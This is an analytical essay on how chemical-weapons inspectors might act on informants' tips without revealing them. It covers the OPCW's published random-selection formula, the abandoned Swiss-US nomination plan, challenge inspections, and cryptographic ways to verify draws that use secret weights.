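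Inspectors can limit the risk to an informant by making more visits without a tip or by acting on only some tips. Suppose, for example, that the state punishes an informant after any visit to plant 37, and she will speak only if doing so raises her risk of punishment by no more than 30 percentage points. If inspectors always follow a tip and otherwise have a 10% chance of visiting, speaking adds 90 points and she stays silent. The inspectorate could raise the chance of a visit without a tip to 70%, but that would take a huge number of visits. It could instead visit after only 40% of tips. She would then speak, and inspectors would visit plant 37 four times as often as under a policy of following every tip, because that policy would keep her silent.

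Visits without a tip also make threats against staff harder to sustain. If inspectors came only after a tip, a state that had frightened everyone into silence would never have to carry out its threat. When random visits continue despite the silence, the state must either punish staff who said nothing, perhaps losing people it needs, or do nothing and weaken its threat.

The model does not fit every tip. When a tip comes from a telephone intercept or a satellite, there is no informant to intimidate, so only the risk of losing the channel matters. And an informant inside a weapons plant is more likely to talk to a foreign intelligence service than to the inspectorate. She would have to trust the service to pass on her tip and the inspectorate to garble its response, and neither can promise her what the other will do.

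Chassang and Padró i Miquel also show that an authority can judge a policy from reports it cannot verify, if it accounts for how the policy affects who reports. Otherwise, an inspectorate could conclude from a lack of reports that a plant is complying when its workers are afraid to report.

### Patrols that receive tips

Conservation rangers face a similar choice more often than inspectors do. *Green Security Game with Community Engagement* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2020) models villagers who tell rangers where poachers are about to strike. The rangers follow a randomized routine patrol unless they receive a tip, in which case they set an ambush, which can mean waiting for hours.

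For a single poacher who knows about the informants, the chance that rangers cover target i is

(1 − w)xᵢ + wzᵢ,

where w is the probability of a tip, xᵢ the routine coverage and zᵢ the chance that the rangers follow a tip about that target. The formula also gives the price of cover in lost deterrence. Suppose a state thinks that forbidden work at plant 37 would have a 20% chance of producing a tip, and the plant's ordinary chance of a visit is 10%. If inspectors always follow tips, the overall chance of a visit is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 100% = 28%. If a tip only raises the chance to 30%, the total is 14%. In this case, the tripling rule halves the risk that a would-be violator faces.

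Huang and colleagues tested their strategies in computer simulations with six targets. Rangers did worse when they planned for naive poachers, who react only to routine patrols, but faced poachers who had adapted to how tips changed the patrols. Rangers who planned for this adaptation recovered some of the loss. Against poachers who knew about the informants from the start, rangers did only slightly worse than against naive ones. In these simulations, then, violators who understood the system reduced the value of tips, but not by much.

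The researchers were surprised to find that the best strategy sometimes left some rangers idle, even when there were enough to protect every target. By guarding a target less, the rangers could lure poachers there and use tips to help catch them. Huang and colleagues say that real patrols sometimes deliberately ignore tips, and they treat this as the same kind of strategy. The result is weak evidence for using missed visits as cover, because the rangers in the model hold back to attract poachers, and the payoffs don't account for the harm of exposing an informant. The model also assumes that every tip is correct.

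Shen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *When to Follow the Tip*, dropped the assumption that informants simply want to help. In their model, the informant has private interests and decides what to report based on how the patrol will respond. There can be infinitely many kinds of informant, but they proved that the defender can still do as well as possible with a fairly small set of patrol plans that grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. An inspectorate has similar reasons to consider motives, since an engineer who reports plant 37 may want revenge on its manager, and a rival government may want the inspectors to waste a visit.

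### When the models stop applying

The case for holding back a tip is strongest when inspectors and the state will meet many more times. An inspectorate may expect decades of visits, but a director whose term ends in a few months, or a government that doubts the agreement will survive, is in a position more like the last month of the earlier game. Both have a reason to use the tip now and leave others to deal with the damage.

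Commitment is another weak point. An inspectorate that has promised to follow only three tips in ten will find the promise hard to keep when a convincing tip arrives. If the state expects it to give in, the state will assume that a visit to plant 37 is ten times likelier with a tip than without one, and the promise will add no cover even if the inspectorate keeps it. In Aumann and Maschler's game the inspectors need no promise, because concealment is in their own interest. But in real inspections the two sides' interests partly overlap, since both may prefer honest compliance to a violation that inspectors catch, and Kilgour and Brams's result shows how much a binding promise can add in such cases.

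The state may also not know the inspectorate's policy, in which case it cannot calculate exactly what a visit reveals. But keeping the policy secret gives less lasting protection than it seems to. Aumann and Maschler found a strategy that lets the uninformed side hold the informed side to the same value, cav u(p), in the long run, even without knowing which policy the informed side is following.

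All this assumes the violation will still be there later. Atkinson, Kress and Lange (2016), in *When is Information Sufficient for Action?*, studied the opposite case, in which a searcher receives unreliable tips about a target's location and must choose between raiding a site and waiting for more information as an attack approaches. If there are two possible sites, the searcher should raid the more likely one once its probability passes a threshold. The threshold falls as the attack becomes more imminent or more harmful relative to a mistaken raid.

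When there are very many possible sites, two tips about the same one are almost conclusive, so the choice is usually between acting on the first tip and waiting for a second. Suppose 80% of tips are right, and a mistaken raid counts as a loss of 1 and an attack as a loss of 2. If the expected time to the attack is ten times the average gap between tips, Atkinson and colleagues' formulas give an expected loss of 0.36 for acting on the first tip and 0.42 for waiting. If it is 100 times the gap, the expected loss is 0.22 for acting on the first tip and 0.05 for waiting. They include lost intelligence sources in the loss from a mistaken raid, but a successful raid ends their game, so any source it exposes adds nothing to the expected loss.

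An inspectorate has to weigh the value of catching the violation at plant 37, V, against the loss if the state finds the source, L, which includes harm to the informant and the loss of later tips. Suppose the state initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the inspectorate has a tip, and will hunt for the source and find it if that estimate passes 50%. With ten visits a year, always following the tip raises the estimate just above 50%, so the inspectorate loses the source. Under the tripling rule the source stays safe, but inspectors reach the plant only 30% of the time.

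If the evidence will be gone within the year, going straight to plant 37 gains 0.7V but loses L, so the inspectorate should use the tip openly when L is less than 0.7V. If the evidence will last three years, the tripling rule has a 66% chance of reaching the plant in time, so open use makes sense only when L is less than 0.34V. Catching a shipment of nerve agent due to leave next week could easily justify losing a source, but finding a production line that will run for years would have to be worth about three times as much as the source.

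Inspectors can act on some tips at any time with little loss. If the informant has already left the country with her family, L may be little more than the loss of whatever she could still have reported. Because a draw gives no cover at an undeclared site, waiting makes sense there only if it might produce another explanation for the visit. If the ordinary draw picks plant 37 this month, the inspectors can go there without adding to the state's suspicion, as long as they don't walk straight to the back laboratory.

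## How are chemical plants drawn for inspection?

The OPCW uses a computer program to draw most of the chemical plants it inspects, and it has published the formula. Its figures can replace the invented odds for plant 37, and they show whether a tip could influence the draw.

### Which plants go into the draw

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts industrial plants by the chemicals they handle. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents, blister agents and other substances with very few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 chemicals have small-scale legitimate uses, and Schedule 3 chemicals have large-scale ones. A fourth category, "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that make organic chemicals on none of these lists but have equipment that could also make ingredients for weapons. In its annual report on 2024, OPCW (2025) counted 5,072 plants open to inspection, of which 4,441 were in this fourth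 category.

The OPCW assesses risk when it chooses among Schedule 2 plants, but the treaty requires random selection for Schedule 3 plants and the fourth category. Part IX, paragraph 11 of its Verification Annex provides that OPCW staff "shall randomly select plant sites for inspection through appropriate mechanisms". The paragraph then lists three weighting factors, quoted in Sengupta and Hassan's *Optimal Site Selection Strategy for Inspection Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*: a fair geographical spread, the OPCW's information about each plant and its activities, and proposals by states. The OPCW leaves out the last factor because states have not agreed on how it should work.

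The treaty requires at least 120 hours' notice for both kinds of plant in the draw, compared with 48 hours for Schedule 2 plants. Five days is long enough to move a lot of equipment, and in 2024 states discussed increasing the notice. A visit may last no more than 24 hours unless the host agrees to extend it.

The treaty also limits each plant to two visits a year. It caps a state's yearly total for Schedule 3 and fourth-category plants at three plus 5% of the number it has declared, or 20, whichever is lower. A state with 100 such plants can receive at most eight of these visits a year, two fewer than in the earlier example. The limit of 20 applies to any state with 340 or more.

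### How the OPCW scores a plant

The current method for the fourth category took effect in 2012. The OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) sets it out in full. The program first gives each plant a relevance score, called A15:

A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A.

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| N | Number of production units on the site that make organic chemicals |
| M | 3 if the site makes 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes a year, 1 if it makes less or more |
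| G | 1, 3 or 7, depending on the group of products |
| P | 7 if at least one unit makes a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, otherwise 1 |
| A | 1 if the site has had no inspection in the past ten years, otherwise the number of years since the last one divided by 10 |

Suppose plant 37 has four production units, makes 5,000 tonnes a year of products in the top group, uses phosphorus and has never had an inspection. Its score is 8 × 3 × 7 × 7 × 1 = 1,176. A plant with one unit that makes 500 tonnes of a chemical in the bottom group, without any of the three elements, scores 1.

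The OPCW set the values of G to match what its inspectors had found relevant on earlier visits. Phosphorus, sulphur and fluorine matter because many chemical weapons contain them. Sarin, for example, contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulphur. The rule for M gives the very largest sites no extra weight, probably because a plant built to make one bulk product is hard to convert.

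Four of the five factors come from the state's declarations, and the fifth comes from the OPCW's record of past visits. None of them measures suspicion, so plant 37's score would still be 1,176 even if a foreign intelligence service knew that the plant was making an ingredient of nerve gas.

### Pools and probabilities

The program next sorts the plants into four pools. It ranks each state's never-inspected plants by score and puts the top third in pool A, the middle third in pool B and the bottom third in pool C. It then merges the A pools of all states into one, and does the same with B and C. Pool D holds plants that have already been inspected. Since 2014 it has also included sites inspected only under another part of the treaty, such as the rules for Schedule 2.

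The OPCW reserves a share of each year's inspections for pool D. That share was 5% from 2005 to 2011 and had risen to 20% by 2015. The OPCW draws 85% of the remaining inspections from pool A, 10% from pool B and 5% from pool C. These three pools are roughly equal in size, so an average plant in pool A is about 17 times as likely to be inspected as one in pool C.

The OPCW's 2011 note explains this split as a balance between targeting and deterrence. If inspectors never went to low-scoring plants, a violator would know where to hide. The note does not cite protecting intelligence as a reason.

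Within a pool, the chance of a visit depends on both the state and the plant. Let nᵢ be the number of plants that state i has in the pool and Sᵢ the sum of their scores. The state receives

geographical points = 1 + √nᵢ / 2 and technical points = 1 + √Sᵢ / 2.

Let gᵢ be the state's share of all the geographical points in the pool and tᵢ its share of all the technical points. Its chance of providing the next plant drawn is the average of the two shares. Its plants divide the geographical half equally and the technical half in proportion to their scores, so the chance of drawing a plant with score s is

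P = ½ × (gᵢ / nᵢ + tᵢ × s / Sᵢ).

For example, suppose that only two states have plants in pool A.

| | Large state | Small state |
|---|---|---|
| Plants in the pool | 100 | 4 |
| Sum of scores | 10,000 | 256 |
| Geographical points | 6 | 2 |
| Geographical share | 75% | 25% |
| Technical points | 51 | 9 |
| Technical share | 85% | 15% |
| Chance in one draw | 80% | 20% |

The large state has 25 times as many plants but only four times the chance of a visit, because the square roots make each additional plant count for less.

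A low-scoring plant in the small state can be more likely to receive a visit than a high-scoring plant in the large state. In each draw, a plant in the large state has a 0.8% chance of selection if it scores 100 and a 2.5% chance if it scores 500. A plant in the small state that scores only 10 has a 3.4% chance.

The small state's plant also offers better cover. Ten draws a year at these odds would select the small state's plant in about 29% of years and the large state's 100-point plant in about 8%. Suppose, as before, that officials initially think there is a 10% chance that inspectors have a tip, and believe inspectors would always act on one. A visit would raise that estimate to 27% in the small state and 59% in the large one.

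States argued about these weights for years. From 2002 to 2007, the program first picked a state, giving each an equal chance, then picked a plant within it. With about 100 inspections a year and 77 states, each state could expect roughly 1.3 inspections a year, whether it had one plant or several hundred.

Sengupta and Hassan tested the geographical part of the newer formula against a different goal, that of maximising the number of countries where inspectors find at least one violation. In one of their cases, the expected number was 0.978 under the formula and 0.982 under the best possible rule. They assumed that inspectors are equally likely to find a violation at any plant in any country, which an intelligence service with a tip would not assume.

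### Who runs the draw

Gulay and Forman (2015), in *Data Analytics and the CWC*, describe the selection procedure. Staff check the declarations for errors, run several rounds of simulations and look at how the results are distributed across pools and regions. They correct the data where necessary and then freeze it. The OPCW's Director-General runs the program, and the official list goes to the branch that plans industry inspections.

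The draw for a whole year takes place before the year begins. The program selected plants for 2022 from the declarations states had made by 5 November 2021. On the same timetable, a tip that arrived in February would come nine months before the next draw, and a visit from that draw would take place 11 to 22 months after the tip.

Gulay and Forman mention no outside witness to the draw and no means for a state to check it afterwards. A state therefore has to trust that the Director-General used the first official result and that nobody added a plant by hand. Nothing public suggests that anyone has tampered with a draw. But if a state already suspects the OPCW of working with Western intelligence, being told that the plants were chosen at random may not reassure it much.

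### What the draws have produced

The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) examines the plan for 2022. The budget that year allowed for only 110 inspections of fourth-category plants, but the report analyses a list of 162 to make the results comparable with the previous year's. Plants that scored 100 or more made up 22% of those open to inspection and 40% of those on the list, so each was about 2.4 times as likely to be listed as a lower-scoring plant.

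The targeting is weaker than the OPCW had expected. In 2011 it predicted that 54% of inspections would go to plants scoring 100 or more. The pools separate plants by relevance, with median scores of 55 in pool A, 9 in pool B and 1 in pool C. Within a pool, however, the OPCW found that the score had little effect on which plants the program picked. Plants scoring below 10 made up 14% of pool A but 25% of the plants chosen from it. This may be because, as in the two-state example, a small country's top third can include low-scoring plants and the geographical points favour small countries.

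Chance also produces large differences between states with similar numbers of plants. Those with 105 to 160 plants were due to receive from two to nine inspections in 2022. A government in that group would learn almost nothing about a leak from its total number of inspections.

No later report on the draw's performance appears to be public. The OPCW's annual report for 2024 shows no new formula. It says that the selection followed the 2014 rule on mixed sites, and that states consulted in 2024 on how well the selection was working. The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections that year, 137 of them at fourth-category plants and 10 at Schedule 3 plants, so the draw accounted for nearly three-quarters of the total.

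These visits have rarely found anything serious. Sengupta and Hassan report that 521 inspections of fourth-category plants between April 2000 and December 2007 found no violations. In 2024 inspectors recorded no uncertainties at any industrial site, although 11 of the 200 inspections raised issues that needed further attention. In 108 of the 200, inspectors recommended that the state add information to its declarations. Paperwork problems are common enough that a follow-up question about a plant's records need not look suspicious.

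### How much the draw would hide

According to Gulay and Forman, the OPCW planned 169 inspections among 4,278 fourth-category plants in 2015, so the average plant had about a 4% chance of inspection. If inspectors were certain to visit a plant they had a tip about, a visit would be about 25 times as likely with a tip as without one, and would raise suspicion of a tip from 10% to about 74%.

The pools differ widely around that average. Suppose pools A, B and C each held 1,000 plants and the OPCW divided its 135 first-time visits for 2015 among them in the usual way. The chance of a visit would be 11.5% in pool A, 1.4% in pool B and 0.7% in pool C. A visit prompted by a tip would raise suspicion to 49% in pool A, 89% in pool B and 94% in pool C.

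A violator has two reasons to put secret work in a plant with a low score. Random visits seldom go there, and any visit that does come is stronger evidence of an informant. The violator also knows roughly what the score is, because the formula is public and the state supplied most of the data. The state could lower the score by falsely declaring a less sensitive product group, although visiting inspectors might notice.

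The OPCW's 2024 figures allow the same calculation for each category of plant, assuming every plant in a category is equally likely to be visited.

| Category | Open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Likelihood ratio if a tip always leads to a visit | Suspicion after a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 | 22% |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 | 38% |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 | 81% |
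| Other chemical production | 4,441 | 137 | 32 | 78% |

The two categories in which the OPCW selects plants at random offer the worst cover for intelligence-driven inspections. Inspectors visit Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 plants so often that another visit is unremarkable, even though these plants are not selected at random. The frequency of ordinary visits can therefore matter more for hiding a tip than random selection does. The figures for Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 plants may be too favourable, because a state that can predict which plants are due for a visit will be more suspicious of an early one.

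In the random categories, the treaty caps visits, so the OPCW can't improve its cover much by making more of them. If a state has 100 plants, the cap of eight visits allows an average chance of selection of at most 8%, so a visit prompted by a tip would raise suspicion to at least 58% at an average plant. Reducing the likelihood ratio to 3 would take 34 visits, more than four times the cap. Suspicion would be higher in states with more plants, reaching 85% with 1,000 plants and the maximum of 20 visits. With 20 plants and four visits, it could be as low as 36%.

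A state can also use past inspections to estimate the chance that one of its plants will be inspected. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) lists inspections in the United Kingdom for every year since 1997. From 2016 to 2025, inspectors made 40 visits to British producers of organic chemicals, and between 66 and 91 organisations a year submitted declarations about such production. If each organisation counts as one plant, the average chance of a visit was about 5% a year, but the rate ranged from one visit among 73 organisations in 2022 to six among 69 in 2024.

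Much of this variation has nothing to do with intelligence. The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, then 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. If the number of drawn plants fell in proportion, the average plant's chance of a visit in 2021 was about 1.3%. A visit prompted by a tip would then have raised a 10% suspicion to about 89%, compared with 74% in 2015.

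Inspection numbers have since recovered, but they depend on funding. The OPCW (2025) approved 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027 in its budget decision. India had pressed for a return to 241 in a statement to the other member states, *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025). A year later the organisation was missing a quarter of its annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reports that the Director-General told staff that operational activities would pause in December. A lasting cut in routine inspections would weaken the cover they provide for intelligence-driven ones.

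### Could a tip influence a visit?

All these calculations assume that inspectors with a tip would be certain to visit the plant, but the published method gives them no way to arrange that. The formula has no input for a tip, and the treaty requires random selection, which rules out adding plant 37 to the list by hand. Even when a state reaches its cap and the OPCW has to move an inspection to another country, the OPCW follows the order in which the program drew the plants.

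The OPCW could try to change the data instead. If a tip suggested that plant 37 had declared the wrong group of products, staff could ask the state for a correction during the checks before the draw. Moving the plant from the bottom group to the top one would multiply its score by seven and might lift it from pool C to pool A. But the state would have to agree to the correction, and asking about one line of one plant's declaration could reveal the tip.

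Planners have more freedom after the draw, because the published method determines which plants inspectors visit but not the order of the visits. If the program has already picked plant 37, the planners could bring the visit forward to a month when the informant expects the secret work to be under way. The choice of plant would still be random, and only the date would depend on the tip. Planners also have ordinary reasons for choosing dates. In 2024, they combined inspections into 54 multi-stop missions, 42 of them within a single country, to save resources. Moving the date doesn't help if the draw has missed the plant, which would have happened about 97% of the time in 2024.

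Inspectors would still have to behave normally when they arrived. The 24-hour limit helps, because they can't stay longer at a plant they suspect unless the host agrees. Sampling is more revealing because it is rare. Only six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024 included sampling and analysis. Even if all six took place at fourth-category plants, that was about 4% of the visits there. If inspectors always took samples when they had a tip, sampling would be at least 23 times as likely on those visits as on random ones. Seeing samples taken would then raise a host's suspicion of a tip from 10% to at least 72%, even at a plant that really had been chosen at random.

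A second visit soon afterwards would be even harder to explain. After a first inspection, a plant moves to pool D, and a year later its score is only a tenth of what it would otherwise be. In 2019 the OPCW further reduced the chance that a recently inspected plant would be drawn again, after some states complained about repeat visits. Only 16 of the 162 plants on the 2022 list had been inspected before. If inspectors left plant 37 still believing their informant, they would probably have to wait years for it to be drawn again.

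## Would states accept secret suspicions in the draw?

The OPCW leaves states' proposals out of the draw for fourth-category plants, although paragraph 11(c) of Part IX still allows it to include them. If the OPCW included them, a government with an informant at a plant could propose that plant and raise its chance of selection without accusing anybody.

The treaty's negotiators put off deciding how such nominations should work. Paragraph 25 required states to choose, in the treaty's third year, a basis for making proposals, such as a regional one. The treaty took effect in 1997, so the decision was due by 2000. States had not made it when the OPCW began inspecting these plants that year.

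### The Swiss-US proposal

Switzerland and the United States proposed the most detailed plan for nominations. The United States held a workshop on 5 February 2004 to explain it, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, a cable to Washington from the US Embassy in The Hague (2004). Most of the diplomats judging the plan had no technical training, and the mathematics had put them off.

The plan had three parts. A geographical weighting would direct more inspections to countries with large chemical industries without overwhelming the largest. OPCW staff would distribute 100 points among plants, giving no more than five to any plant and 15 to any country. Each state could distribute 100 points by any method it liked, and the OPCW would average the states' points. The average would count in full only if at least 25 states took part.

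A simplified version shows how much one government could achieve. Suppose the OPCW makes 130 draws a year directly from 4,000 plants, and 25 states nominate. Geography, the OPCW's points and the nominations each have a one-third weight. All the points are spread evenly except those of one state, which puts a fraction f of its points on plant 37. These weights and the single-stage draw are assumptions, since the real plan first drew a state and then a plant within it. Plant 37's chance in each draw is then roughly

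P = 1/4,000 + f / (3 × 25),

and its chance of at least one visit in the year is 1 − (1 − P)^130. The last column of the table assumes that the inspected state's officials start with a 10% suspicion of a tip and know how a government with a tip would nominate.

| Points on plant 37 | Chance of a visit in a year | Likelihood ratio | Suspicion after a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 3% | 1 | 10% |
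| 5 | 11% | 3.5 | 28% |
| 20 | 32% | 10 | 52% |
| 100 | 83% | 26 | 74% |

A government that used all its points would probably get the inspection it wanted, but with little cover. Suspicion would reach 74%, close to the 78% it would reach if inspectors were certain to visit plant 37. A five-point limit would work much like the tripling rule. The embassy mentioned this limit only for OPCW staff, but applying it to states as well would have given their nominations reasonable cover.

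The limit would have restrained OPCW staff much less, because their points would not have been averaged with anyone else's. Five staff points on plant 37 would have given it an 89% chance of a visit, higher than any single government could have given it. Staff probably could not have used their points to act on a tip, since the treaty ties this factor to information about a plant's characteristics and activities.

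Other states' nominations could also provide cover. The American presenters suggested simple rules for governments without the staff to study thousands of declarations. One was to give all points to plants handling phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine in the five neighbouring countries. If ten of the 25 states each spread their points over 200 such plants, including plant 37, its ordinary chance of a visit rises to 11%. If another government then puts all its points on plant 37, the chance is 84%, but a visit raises suspicion to only 46%, compared with 74% before.

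The embassy presented nominations as a way to apply all three of the treaty's weighting factors and did not describe hiding intelligence as a purpose of the plan. A CIA arms-control office was on the cable's distribution list, but so were the Commerce Department and the Joint Staff, so its inclusion is weak evidence of motive. The plan could have provided cover for intelligence, but only if the inspected state could not see the nominations. In the example, 100 points from one state would give plant 37 an average of four, 160 times that of an ordinary plant. A government that saw this could clear out the plant before the draw. Delegates at the workshop asked about confidentiality, but the embassy did not record who would have had access to the points.

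### The objections

Italy objected that letting OPCW staff and states allocate points against individual countries could politicize the process. The workshop considered what would happen if several states agreed to nominate plants in the same country. In the simplified version, five such states would direct about nine extra visits a year there if 25 states nominated in total, and about two if 100 did. If only those five nominated and their points counted in full, they would direct 43. The treaty's cap on visits to each country would also limit these visits.

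The 25-state threshold therefore makes sense as protection against collusion, but wider participation weakens a nomination based on a tip. With 100 states taking part, a government that put all its points on plant 37 would have only a 37% chance of getting it visited that year.

In March the US Embassy in The Hague (2004) reported that many delegations shared the worry about politicization. They discussed nominating sites or activities of concern instead of countries or regional groups, and seemed to think that general rules could prevent open political targeting. But a general rule is a poor way to act on a tip. A government could favour all phosphorus plants without accusing anyone, but this would barely help inspectors reach plant 37. If it wrote a narrower rule that fitted only five plants, each would get 20 points and plant 37's chance would rise to 32%, but other states might ask why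 the government had chosen such an odd rule.

Brazil insisted that any method respect the treaty's annex on confidential information. This could have limited what governments knew when they nominated plants, because a careful nomination requires reading other countries' declarations about their factories. A government acting on intelligence needs those declarations less, because it already has a plant in mind.

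India asked why the plan drew a state first and then a plant, and why all three weighting factors applied at both stages. Drawing in two stages would change how much a nomination counts. Suppose 40 countries have 100 plants each, and nominations have a one-third weight at each stage. A government that put all its points on plant 37 would have a 66% chance of getting it visited, compared with 83% in a single-stage draw. The question mattered for cover as well as fairness, because a state cannot work out what a visit reveals without knowing how the stages combine.

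The treaty supported the defenders of nominations, and nobody at the February workshop argued that the method then in use met its requirements. But interest in nominations was limited, and when the American delegation handed out a trial nomination form, only 15 of about 45 people filled it in.

A violator could also keep a plant out of the draw altogether by submitting an incomplete declaration. When a declaration didn't show whether a plant was open to inspection, OPCW staff asked the state to clarify and held off inspecting until it replied. According to the embassy's March cable, at least 37 declared plants escaped inspection in 2003 for this reason, 18 of them in the fourth category. If plant 37 were among them, it could not have been inspected, however many points it had. States were about to adopt a decision on these requests, and Cuba had suggested sending a reminder after 60 days.

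### Why the OPCW left nominations out

The Director-General changed the draw in 2007 and again in 2011 but left nominations out both times. The OPCW explained that both methods were interim, to be used until states agreed on a definitive one. The Director-General could improve how the draw used geography and technical information on his own, but the treaty gave the decision on nominations to the states.

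The 2007 change also removed one reason to keep negotiating. The US State Department (2009) noted in *CWC*, instructions to its delegation, that inspections in 2008 had shifted towards countries with more plants and towards plants of high or medium relevance. The Swiss-US plan had sought a similar geographical shift. The department told the delegation to support the new method for another year and asked for a continued mix of high-, medium- and low-relevance plants, but it did not ask the delegation to revive nominations. That mix gives inspectors an innocent reason to visit a low-scoring plant, though the department did not mention cover.

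The draw still appears to leave out nominations, and the OPCW listed no separate talks on them among its 2024 consultations. After more than two decades without agreement, states seem unlikely to accept one another's secret suspicions as a weighting factor soon.

### Asking openly

A government with a tip can request a challenge inspection instead, but it must identify the exact site and explain its suspicion. States must also refrain from unfounded requests, according to *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC* from IDSA, an Indian defence institute. These requirements make it hard to disguise a request as a random choice.

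The request is hard to block, however. The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop an inspection and needs a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes on a 41-member council. A government willing to reveal its suspicion can therefore expect to get its inspection, whereas even 100 points in the Swiss-US draw would have left a 17% chance that the plant was not selected.

The requesting state may also send an observer, whose expertise can be another clue. In Tucker's fictional case, the United States sent a Defense Department chemist who knew how to produce chemical weapons. The United States didn't provide his biography, but his questions could have revealed his expertise to his hosts. A specialist in one rare nerve agent would reveal more.

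As of July 2025, no state had requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, the OPCW confirmed in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States of a violation at its Guantanamo Bay base, but neither accuser asked for an inspection. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, complained that year that some states wrongly treated challenge inspections as an abuse of political power.

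The wish to protect sources may explain some of this restraint, but the record cannot show how much. The accuser could also look foolish if an inspection found nothing. The OPCW attributes the restraint to states' preference for special missions, including ones to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia and the United Kingdom, to deal with the use or threatened use of chemical weapons. An attack usually leaves victims and samples, so investigating one depends less on a secret source than finding a hidden production line does. Some states have also neglected the procedure; by May 2025, 51 of the treaty's 193 members had not designated any point of entry for inspectors.

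States do make milder accusations in public. In March 2026, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom formally asked Russia for clarification through the Executive Council, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026). Mauritania, Chad and Benin had earlier made such requests about Sudan. These requests name the suspected state but do not send inspectors to a particular building.

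Syria shows how an open decision can protect later tips. In 2016 the Executive Council ordered inspections twice a year at each of two sites of a Syrian research centre, at Barzah and Jamrayah. The order required sampling, gave inspectors access to every room and let the OPCW choose the dates. Everybody knew the sites were under suspicion, but another visit or more sampling revealed little about any new tip because the order already required both. Inspectors could have timed a visit to follow up fresh intelligence without drawing much notice, although nothing public shows that they did.

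This works only for a site that states are willing to treat openly as suspect. The schedule can also slip. The OPCW had completed only 11 rounds by November 2024 and cancelled the next one because of the security situation in Syria. If visits become irregular, a sudden return to the site may again need an explanation.

### How could states check a draw with secret weights?

If states did accept nominations, they would want proof that the OPCW had followed the rules. Publishing all the weights would be the simplest proof, but it would expose the tips. Cryptography offers a way to prove compliance while keeping the tips secret. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposed a similar approach for checking computerised government decisions whose rules or data must stay partly secret.

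One of their tools is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. A government locks in its nominations by publishing a coded number. The number does not reveal the nominations, but the government cannot later claim that it sealed different ones. A common form is

C = g^m × h^r,

where m is the number of points for a plant, r is a random secret, and g and h are fixed public values. The calculation takes place in a mathematical group chosen to make it impractical to change m afterwards. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their points. Anybody could therefore combine 25 states' commitments for plant 37 into one for its total without learning how many points it received.

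The other tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. A government could prove that its points add up to 100 and that it gave no plant more than five. The OPCW could prove that its list of inspections followed from the sealed nominations and the published formula.

The random numbers need protection too. In the draw where plant 37 has ten tickets and each of the other 99 plants has one, plants 1 to 36 hold tickets 1 to 36, and plant 37 holds tickets 37 to 46. If the OPCW announces that ticket 42 won and that inspectors will visit plant 37, the state knows that somebody gave the plant extra tickets, because ticket 42 would belong to plant 42 in an even draw.

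To prevent this, the OPCW could first commit to a secret random number. States would then jointly produce a public one, each committing to its contribution before seeing anyone else's. The winning ticket would depend on both numbers. Because the OPCW would have fixed its number first, it could not steer the result, and states could not work out the winning ticket without knowing that number. A zero-knowledge proof would confirm that the OPCW had combined the two numbers correctly. The rules would also have to cover refusals to reveal a contribution, since a participant could otherwise force a new draw whenever it disliked the likely result.

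Cryptography would let the OPCW keep its weights secret without asking states to trust it blindly. But it would not lower the likelihood ratio, however good the proof. If a tip makes a visit 26 times more likely, a visit still raises a 10% suspicion of a tip to 74%. Cryptography also could not prove that a nomination rested on sound intelligence, and would make it harder for a country to discover that its rivals had coordinated against it. Limits on points per country, also proved cryptographically, would answer part of Italy's objection.

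### What insiders could still leak

Whoever chooses the nominations in a government could leak the tip behind them, even if OPCW staff never saw it. Staff are a further risk because the OPCW recruits from its member states. In Tucker's scenario, two citizens of the suspected country work at the OPCW, one of them as an inspector.

Staff would have many chances to notice a strong nomination in the simulations they run before the official draw. If plant 37 had an 83% chance of selection, it would appear in about five of every six simulations, while an ordinary plant would appear in about one of every 31. An employee could guess that plant 37 had received special attention without seeing any nominations.

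The OPCW could split the data so that no single office saw the weights. For example, a state could divide four points into 61, −80 and 23 and send each number to a different custodian. Each number would look random by itself, but the three would add up to four. The custodians' computers could carry out the draw jointly without revealing the totals to any of them. This would protect against one dishonest custodian but not against all three working together. It also would not help if someone briefed the inspectors on the tip before they left.

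### Would a secretly altered draw be a deception?

Secret nominations need not require deception. States that had agreed to the rule would know that hidden suspicions could affect any draw, but not which plants had been nominated. The OPCW could truthfully tell a host that its plant had been selected in a random draw whose weights included confidential nominations.

Such a rule would still burden innocent states. If nominations had a one-third weight, they would account for about 43 of 130 visits a year. A host with nothing to hide might reasonably wonder which rival had nominated its plant, and a routine inspection would no longer be free of accusation. That strengthens Italy's objection. Broad nominations would reduce the problem, since a visit under a rule about phosphorus plants would not imply suspicion of any one factory.

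The OPCW has published a formula that leaves out nominations and has told its members that it uses this formula. If staff secretly gave plant 37 extra weight, they would deceive every member, including those that had complied with the treaty. They would also be making a decision that the treaty reserves for states. A violator could then dispute the inspection itself and draw attention away from what inspectors had found.

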